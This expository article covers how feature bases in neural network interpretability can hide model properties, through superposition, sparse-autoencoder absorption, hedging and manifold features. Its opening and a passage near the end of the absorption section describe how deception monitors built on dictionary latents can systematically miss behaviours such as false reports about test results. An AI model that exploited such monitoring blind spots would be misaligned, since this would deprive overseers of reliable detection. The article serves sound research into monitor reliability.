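# How the Choice of Feature Basis in Neural Network Interpretability Hides Some Model Properties

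## What a feature basis is, and how one can hide a property

Neural network interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes between its input and its output. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which each later layer turns into another list, and none of the numbers comes with a label. Researchers therefore rewrite the lists in coordinates they hope to understand, such as the activity of single neurons, the entries of a learned dictionary, the output of a small trained classifier, or the words of the model's vocabulary. A *feature basis* is the set of directions or coordinates that an analyst uses for this. The word "basis" is used loosely, because many such sets contain more directions than a strict mathematical basis can have.

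A property may be easy to see in one basis, spread over many coordinates in another, and not visible at all in a third. Someone who inspects a language model for deception, harmful intent or a concealed goal may therefore find nothing in the chosen coordinates even when the property is present.

Ordinary numerals behave the same way. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist Marr pointed out that decimal notation makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, while binary notation does the reverse. In binary, 64 becomes 1000000, which is easy to recognize as a power of two, and 1000 becomes 1111101000, which is hard to recognize as a power of ten, even though converting between the notations loses no information.

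### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, for each token position, it computes a vector of numbers, the *activation*. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer one running vector per position, the *residual stream*, passes through the whole network. Each layer reads from it and adds its own result to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the stream after layer i as

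r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

Here a is the output of the layer's attention block, which carries information between token positions, and m is the output of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

A *feature* is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents: that the text is French, say, or that the coming verb should be plural. Some authors mean something narrower. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, had in mind properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They also treated features as directions in the space of activations. If feature i has the direction wᵢ and is present with strength fᵢ, the activation is the sum

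x = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

and an analyst can try to measure a feature by projecting x onto a suitable direction.

The obvious directions to try are the axes, one for each number in the vector. Whether they deserve special attention depends on the part of the network. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each number separately, and this distinguishes the axes from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis and reserve the word *neuron* for them. The residual stream has no such operation, so one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and get a model with identical outputs but different axes. Training partly breaks this symmetry. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes particular axes whose statistics differ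 systematically from the rest after training, and *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) places the axes between an arbitrary coordinate system and a set of interpretable axes.

### Superposition, and the move away from neurons

Even where the axes are privileged, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explained this by *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five, with a ReLU at the end. When the features were dense (present most of the time), the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.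 At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

When feature directions are not perpendicular, a reading along one also picks up part of its neighbours. This interference is limited because rare features are seldom active at the same time, and the ReLU filters out much of the small error. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

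*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. Older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot find a separate direction for every feature either, because they return at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give this limit as the reason for learning an overcomplete dictionary, which has more directions than the layer has dimensions.

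Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues take two features that lie on perpendicular neuron axes and rotate both features by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, and reversing the rotation puts each feature back on its own neuron axis.

Neurons may be better units than their reputation suggests. Part of the case against them came from comparing them with learned dictionaries at the output of the MLP, where the last matrix has already mixed the neurons together and the axes are not privileged. Arora and colleagues instead took the values just before that matrix and looked for the smallest set of units that could carry subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets were about a hundred times smaller than at the MLP output. With a better method of estimating each unit's effect, about 200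 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, so neurons matched dictionaries on this task.

### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary from unlabelled activations. It rebuilds each activation x from a much longer vector z in which most entries are zero. The basic version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, consists of an encoder, a decoder and a training loss:

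z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c to make the loss small. Each entry of z is a *latent*, the matching column of D is its direction, and the columns together form the *dictionary*. The first term of the loss is the squared size of the *reconstruction error*, the part of the activation that the SAE's output fails to reproduce. The second term, a sparsity penalty with weight λ, adds up the sizes of the latents. Without this penalty, an SAE could copy its input and separate nothing (Shu, Wu et al., 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Too heavy a penalty makes it lose information. The usual measure of sparsity is *L0*, the average number of latents active at once. It is typically much smaller than the dictionary, perhaps a few dozen out of a hundred thousand.

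The common variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative entries to zero and leaves it to the penalty to push small positive ones down.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, sets everything below it to zero, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their sizes.

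*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed JumpReLU because a penalty on size also shrinks latents that should be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each variant suits a different arrangement of concepts in the activations.

A *linear probe* starts from the other end. The analyst picks a property, collects activations from examples with and without it, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

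p = σ(w·x + b)

comes out near 1 for the positives and near 0 for the negatives. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used a version for many classes and compared their probes to thermometers, because fitting a probe leaves the network itself unchanged.

An SAE needs no labels and yields thousands or millions of coordinates, which someone must then interpret. A probe learns a single coordinate from labeled examples. That coordinate captures whatever distinguished the positive examples from the negative ones, which may not be the property the analyst had in mind. Analysts also train probes only for properties they have already thought of.

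A successful probe does not show that the network uses the property, either. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through layers with random, untrained weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### How latents get their labels

People can't label millions of latents by hand, so language models do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, showed a model 40 snippets of text on which a latent was active, with the active tokens marked, and asked for a short description. They then gave a model the description and other snippets, and scored the description based on how well the model predicted which snippets activate the latent. Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million latents.

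A latent's label depends on which text snippets it is written from. The snippets that activate a latent most strongly tend to resemble one another, so a label based on them alone describes their superficial similarities. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) therefore uses the five strongest snippets and five random ones, and separately lists the tokens that the latent's direction makes more or less likely as output. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" still scored highly. Some latents have no simple description in terms of input. Paulo and colleagues found one that causes the model to produce words related to reputation, although the texts that activate it follow no simple pattern.

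The scores are also unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation and the phrasing. Together, these changes affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. On one metric, in a small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE type for less than 7%. An analyst who searches the labels for a property can therefore miss a latent that tracks it faithfully.

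### Explicit, recoverable, discarded

We call a property *explicit* in a basis when one or very few coordinates track it. It is *recoverable* when no single coordinate tracks it but it can be computed from several together. It is *discarded* when it can be read from the raw activation but not from the part of the activation that the basis keeps.

Four points in a plane are enough to show all of this. The property is "the first number is larger than the second".

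| Point | Property | x₁ | x₂ | (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | (x₁ + x₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,2) | yes | 3 | 2 | +0.71 | 3.54 |
| (1,0) | yes | 1 | 0 | +0.71 | 0.71 |
| (2,3) | no | 2 | 3 | −0.71 | 3.54 |
| (0,1) | no | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

No threshold on x₁ separates the yes cases from the no cases, because its values 0, 1, 2 and 3 belong to no, yes, no and yes. The same is true of x₂. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ does separate them, so the property is recoverable in the original basis. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes the property explicit, because the scaled difference becomes a coordinate, equal to +0.71 for every yes and −0.71 for every no. If only the scaled sum is kept, the property is discarded. The points (3,2) and (2,3) both become 3.54, and (1,0) and (0,1) both become 0.71, so no calculation can tell a yes from a no.

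The rotation is invertible, so anything one could compute from the old coordinates can also be computed from the new ones, though it may be easier or harder. Sparse and truncated bases can lose information. Suppose a dictionary holds three directions (the sum, the difference and the reversed difference), and a TopK rule keeps only the largest entry. For both (3,2) and (2,3), it keeps only the sum entry, 3.54. The two points therefore get the same representation, even though the squared reconstruction error for each is only 0.5 against a squared length of 13, or less than 4%.

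Large SAEs also lose information that the model needs for its predictions. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the output of a 16-million-latent SAE, its predictions dropped to the level of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more forgiving scale, where deleting the activations altogether scores zero.

Later processing cannot restore information about the input that a basis has discarded, but it can make the remaining information far easier to read. In the image classifier ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 99% of images when applied to the raw pixels and 31% when applied near the last layer, although the later layers held no information that the pixels lacked.

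To test whether a property is explicit in an SAE, Gao and colleagues fit a separate probe to each latent and record the best result. Across 61 properties, this worked substantially better with latents than with the raw axes of the residual stream. Recoverability is harder to test because it depends on which calculations are allowed. Shi and colleagues give an example small enough to solve exactly. Two independent features, each present with a small probability p, share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h) errs only when both features are present, and for p = 1% it accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are. Poor performance by a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that when a more flexible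 probe succeeds, the result may owe more to the power of the probe than to the activations.

Whether a linear probe can detect a property can also depend on how the analyst defines it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified stones as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes that classified them as "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move, reached 99%. A stone's colour is the exclusive-or of whose stone it is and which colour is to move, and no linear probe can compute an exclusive-or from its two inputs.

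### Scoring a detector

A probe or a latent outputs a number, and the usual measure of how well that number detects a property is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0, guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score negative examples higher than positive ones. Each coordinate in the table above can serve as a detector. The difference has an AUROC of 1.0 and the sum has 0.5. The coordinate x₁ scores the positive example higher in three of the four comparisons, so its AUROC is 0.75. The coordinate x₂ does so in only one, which gives 0.25, or 0.75 if its sign is flipped.

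Such a score applies only to the data it was measured on. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) testing applies a detector to data that differ in kind from its training data, and performance can drop sharply. Suppose the training set contains only (3,2), a yes, and (0,1), a no. The linear probe that separates them by the widest margin computes 3x₁ + x₂ and puts its threshold at 6. The training points score 11 and 1, so the probe classifies both correctly. Two new points, (2,3), a no, and (1,0), a yes, score 9 and 3, so the probe gets both wrong and its AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0. In the training pair, the yes also had the larger numbers, and the probe had mostly learned to detect size.

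## Words that start with S: how sparsity merges features

Anyone can check whether a word starts with S, so first letters are a convenient test of whether an SAE latent tracks what it appears to track. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, ran this test on hundreds of SAEs. They found latents that seemed to detect a particular first letter but did not activate on some words starting with it, and they traced these gaps to the sparsity pressure in SAE training.

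### The first-letter experiments

The main model was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the new word, which was always a single token, and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words. The probes served as ground truth, so an activation counted as containing the first letter if the letter could be detected with a probe.

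The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on the same model, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. For each letter, the researchers picked the latent whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Usually one or two latents had a much higher similarity than the rest, but they never classified words as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the latents tended to have high precision and low recall. When a latent was active, the word nearly always started with the right letter, but the latent was inactive on many words that did. In SAEs with a high L0, the latents tended to have low precision and high recall.

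In one SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81. In a prompt full of S-words, it was active on all of them except "short", where latent 1085 was active instead. Latent 1085 responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. To test whether the model used this, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how far the score of the correct letter fell relative to the average wrong letter. Zeroing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, and no other latent's effect came near 0.5. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, zeroing it no longer had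 a significant effect. The model's score for S as the first letter of "short" therefore depended on a latent that looks like a detector for one word.

Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. They measured how common it is in three steps:

1. Find the latents that together track a letter, by adding latents to a small probe for as long as each one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
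2. Collect the words on which all of these latents are inactive although the full probe gets the letter right.
3. Estimate the effect of zeroing each latent on those words. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and beats the runner-up by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. Every SAE the researchers tested showed absorption, including ReLU and TopK SAEs they trained themselves on two other small models. The rate rose as dictionaries got wider and as L0 fell. It varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers.

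The rate can be very high. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) used the same method at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and found a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents over a whole batch instead of for each input.

The measure also undercounts absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the letter latent is only weakened. It doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so zeroing latents at the word has little effect.

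### Why one latent is cheaper than two

In this example, the direction s represents "starts with S" and the direction t represents "is the word *short*". They are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for "snake" is s, and for "short" it is s + t, because "short" also starts with S. The table compares a dictionary that keeps the two directions separate with one that merges them.

| Word | Activation | Latents for s and t | Latents for s and (s + t)/√2 |
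|---|---|---|---|
| snake | s | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| short | s + t | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| dog | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all three words perfectly. On "short", the separate latents have an L0 of 2 and an L1 (the sum of their sizes) of 2, while the merged latent has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of √2, or about 1.41. On the other words, both dictionaries have the same L0 and L1. Any penalty on the number or size of active latents, however small its weight, therefore gives the merged dictionary a lower loss.

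Under an L1 penalty, training can also get there gradually. In a proof by Chanin and colleagues, the encoder of the S latent subtracts a fraction δ of t, and the decoder of the "short" latent adds the same fraction of s. On "short", the S latent then has the value 1 − δ and the other latent has the value 1, and the reconstruction is still exact:

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

The L1 penalty is 2 − δ, which falls steadily from 2 to 1. If decoder directions must have length 1, as in the table, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to √2. In both cases, every small step towards merging lowers the loss.

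A toy SAE with four features behaved as the proof predicts. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one feature (the specific one) could occur only with another (the general one), the SAE merged that pair and kept the other two separate. Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 if the specific feature was present, and to zero if the general feature was also somewhat weaker than usual.

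After absorption, a property that was explicit can still be recovered, but it is no longer explicit. In the merged dictionary, the amount of s is found by adding the first latent to 1/√2 times the second, which gives 1 for both "snake" and "short". For the real letter S, an analyst would have to identify every word latent that has absorbed it and add up their contributions.

### Coloured shapes and feature splitting

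Sparsity can merge features even when neither implies the other. Suppose a network sees only blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and each activation is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. The four directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. An SAE with four latents could use them for blue, red, square and circle, or for the four combinations. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly. On each input, the separate latents have an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2, while the combined latents have an L0 of 1 and an L1 of √2.

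Sparsity therefore favours the combined latents even if later layers read colour and shape separately, in which case the dictionary no longer matches the network's computation. Adjusting the penalty does not help, because neither dictionary has any reconstruction error to trade off against it. With ten colours and ten shapes, separate latents need 20 dictionary entries and combined latents need 100, so wider dictionaries have more room for combinations.

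Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, had already used this kind of argument to explain *feature splitting*, in which several specific latents in a wider SAE replace a general latent in a narrow one. Researchers at Anthropic had found that an SAE with 512 latents had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while one with 16,384 had separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. They suggested that the finer latents might be closer to the model's real features. Till proposed instead that the model represents "the" and the topic separately, and that the SAE combines them so that one latent is active instead of two.

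Till also pointed out that if the dictionary has limited room, a latent for a common combination of features may take the place of a latent for a rare feature, so that the SAE does not represent the rare feature at all.

Splitting can be harmless. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has a latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to find, and using both instead of one raises the F1 score by about 0.08. With absorption, however, the general latent still looks intact, so an analyst has no obvious reason to search for the cases it misses.

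A strong sparsity penalty can also eliminate the specific latents instead. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when this happens for a family of concepts such as apple, banana and pear. Each concept is the sum of a shared "fruit" direction and its own perpendicular direction of length α. If k of them are present, k specific latents reconstruct the activation exactly at a sparsity cost of λk. A single "fruit" latent costs only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. It is cheaper overall when

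λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, but here the dictionary discards the information about which fruits were present. Their formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings where they compared the two losses directly, and SAEs they trained came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real model, Pythia-160m, is less direct. Their preregistered measure mostly reflected the number of concepts in a family, so they developed another one, which held up on word families they had set aside.

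### Hedging, and the choice of L0

Narrow dictionaries have a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features. The first was present 25% of the time, and the second appeared only with the first, in a fifth of those cases. The latent learned the first feature plus about a quarter of the second, when ideally it would have tracked only the first.

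A short calculation gives the same result. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction and there are no offsets, a latent that tracks only the first feature leaves an average squared error of 0.05. Adding 0.24 of the second feature to the direction reduces this to 0.038, the lowest error possible with one direction. The error rises slightly when the first feature occurs alone and falls much more when both occur. This mixing is called *feature hedging*, and it comes from the reconstruction term of the loss. If the two features tend not to occur together, the latent includes a negative amount of the second one.

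| | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Specific latents replace a general one | A general latent has gaps | A latent contains part of another feature |
| Main cause | Sparsity | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| In a wider dictionary | Worse | Worse | Better |

Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs, continuing the training, and checking whether the old latents lost some of the directions that the new ones learned. This happened at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents, but the loss was far greater in the narrow SAEs. Using a narrower SAE to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging.

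Too low an L0 has a similar effect, because the SAE has too few active latents for the features that are present. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy dataset of 50 correlated features, with an average of 11 present at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 found all 50. At an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some features but still had many correct latents, and at an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

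The mixtures also gave a better reconstruction than the true features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true features had 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given L0, and by that standard the correct dictionary would have ranked below the trained SAE.

For SAEs with about 33,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best L0 is around 200. Probes built on a few latents also performed best at about that L0, across more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But the first-letter latents in Gemma Scope were cleanest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best value also differed from letter to letter, so there may be no single correct L0 for a whole dictionary.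 Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this too, because at an L0 of 750 some of their latents seemed to become purer and others more mixed.

### Is the training objective itself at fault?

More data or better optimization might not solve these problems. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, analyses the objective assuming unlimited data. In its model, the objective itself rewards merging and splitting. Absorption arises step by step, because each direction the SAE selects changes what remains to be explained.

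The paper also shows that finding a feature's direction does not guarantee finding the inputs on which the feature is present, or vice versa. In the toy SAE with four features, the general latent's decoder direction was exactly right, but the latent was inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

*On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that, under certain conditions, the best possible solutions recover the true features, and that absorption occurs in solutions that are only locally optimal. Those conditions cannot hold in the "short" example, because with its sparsity penalty the merged dictionary has a lower loss than the separate latents.

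Merging does not always happen where theory predicts it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) found no merging, under its preregistered definition, in any of its 200 toy training runs, even when every feature belonged to a pair in which one implied the other. The SAEs still did not find the right features. They used about ten times as many active latents as there were active features, which may be why merging offered little benefit.

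### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

The best-tested remedy is the *Matryoshka SAE*, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues divide the dictionary into nested groups, so that the first group is contained in the second, the second in the third, and so on. Each group has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is the sum

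‖x − x̂ₘ₁‖² + ‖x − x̂ₘ₂‖² + …

over all group sizes. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" is not. If the S latent is inactive on "short", the smallest group fails to reconstruct s, which adds 1 to the loss. The gap that made an ordinary SAE sparser now has a cost.

On Gemma-2-2B, with five groups, 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, this cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. Its reconstruction explained 70% of the variance in the activations, down from 72%, and training took about 50% longer. Matryoshka SAEs also did considerably better on tests of whether removing the latents for one concept leaves others intact.

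However, the smallest groups are in effect narrow SAEs, so they hedge more. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues note that absorption subtracts specific features from the encoder of a general latent while hedging adds them, so the two can partly cancel. They gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss. When each group counted 0.75 times as much as the next larger one, the SAE did better than both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks, and absorption stayed low. Higher weights worked better on one benchmark, which measures how well an SAE isolates spurious correlations, and the researchers could not explain why. They also showed that a single weight cannot always cancel both effects for every feature.

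*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that two training runs find the same general features. Other proposals change the training differently. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts the patterns of words that occur together in the training text, and reports less absorption on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. *C²R* (2026) attributes the problem to training ordinary SAEs for sparsity on each input separately, and adds a term that encourages them to use latents consistently across inputs.

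### What the top examples leave out

Analysts usually judge a latent by the texts on which it is most active. For latent 6510, those are words that start with S. Reading them won't reveal that "short" is missing, because a list of the strongest activations cannot include inputs on which the latent is zero. Measuring precision won't reveal it either, since precision is also computed only on inputs where the latent is active. Finding the gap requires measuring recall on a set of known positives. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) treats absorption as a special case of latents failing to activate on inputs where they should, and tests for such failures without first writing a description of the latent.

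Absorption matters if a latent is used to detect a behaviour. Suppose a developer monitors a model with a latent labelled "deception", and the dictionary also has a more specific latent for false reports about test results. The general latent might then be inactive on exactly those reports. The errors would be systematic, so the latent would still miss such reports if the developer collected more of them. Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case where such gaps would matter, though their experiments covered only spelling. The developer could also monitor the specific latent, but only after discovering that it exists. A probe trained on the raw activations avoids absorption, and the probes beat the latents of every SAE at identifying first letters, but training a probe requires labelled examples of the behaviour.

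## Days, years and running text: structure that single directions break up

One direction can represent a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word starts with S. Days, years, temperatures and positions in a line of text, however, come in an order or a cycle. Language models often place the activations for such a concept on a curved, low-dimensional shape, which researchers call a *manifold*. A single direction cannot follow a curve, so a dictionary of directions usually has to cover it piece by piece.

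### The weekday circle

The best-known example is the circle formed by the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. Their definition excludes anything that a rotation and a shift can split into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude. It also excludes mixtures of parts that never occur together, such as one direction for each breed of dog. A circle meets the definition because each coordinate carries information about the other and both are nonzero at most points.

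Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for such features. Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to be active on nearly every point. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so training tends to produce many latents with similar directions in the same plane. They grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle, as did the days and the months in Mistral 7B.

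To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions right and Llama 3 8B got 29. On months, they got 125 and 143 out of 144. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle,

(cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

where α is the number of the day. They moved the activation to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. Two coordinates were therefore nearly enough to determine which day the model started from. Having a circle does not guarantee that a model can do the sums, however. GPT-2 has one and got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right.

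In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does not add by moving around the circle like the hand of a clock, even though the circle suggests that method. They located the subspace that carries the sum, around layer 18, and copied its contents between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce "February", and copying from the August question into an addition prompt tended to produce 14 or, oddly, 114. The sums lie on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. A circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

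This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the day that went into the calculation without testing how the calculation worked. But an analyst who inferred the algorithm from the shape of the weekday circle would have been wrong.

The circle may also not be continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, as if the angle tracked time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) disagree in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they moved layer 2 activations in Llama-3.1-8B around the circle in equal steps, the model's output barely changed near each weekday but changed quickly between weekdays. Clock times shifted a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as far.

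Gupta and colleagues also had the model predict the hour at which a train leaves. Moving the weekday's activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step in a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours. In their view, the model has seven separate weekday states arranged in a circle. If so, a dictionary with one latent per weekday may lose little. They caution that weekdays are discrete to begin with, and that continuous concepts such as colour could behave differently.

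### Counting characters in a line

A property with many closely spaced values is a harder test. When text has a fixed line width, a model that predicts the next token must also predict where lines break. It has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the line width, and check whether the next word fits. Its input tokens don't come with character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

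The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe trained on activations after the first layer still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which means that it explained 98.5% of the variance in the count. It could do this because the curve advances steadily along the direction the probe found. An analyst who saw only the probe's score could easily conclude that the model stores the count along that one direction, and miss the rest of the curve's structure.

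The extra dimensions are useful because 150 values along a single line must either sit very close together or reach very large sizes, and a curve avoids both. A curve can also be rotated. Certain attention heads rotate the character-count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width, which makes the match strongest when the line is nearly full. If each quantity were a single number, the same operation could only multiply the two, and their product has no peak near the end of the line.

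Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses the curve. Deleting the curve's six dimensions greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a similar deletion had no effect on a small transformer early in training, but did more damage as the curve formed.

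The researchers had a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, with 10 million latents. Ten of the latents tracked the character count. Each was active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider as the counts rose. For most counts, two of the ten were active, and their relative strengths indicated where the count fell between them. Together, the ten reconstructed the whole curve well, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

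So the count can be recovered from the dictionary but is not explicit in it. The researchers call this a "complexity tax" because the description in terms of latents is true but has many more parts than it needs. Even so, they needed the latents to find the curve. They had started with probes and made little progress, partly because they trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. Reading the texts that activated each latent did not help much either. Dozens of latents seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only on synthetic text with known counts. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports the same problem for open models, where automatic labels often miss what a latent does in counting.

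### What each encoder assumes

How a dictionary divides up a curve depends partly on its encoder. Hindupur and colleagues describe the common encoders in one framework. Each takes the vector v that its matrix and offset produce and replaces it with the nearest point in some permitted set S:

Π(v) = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

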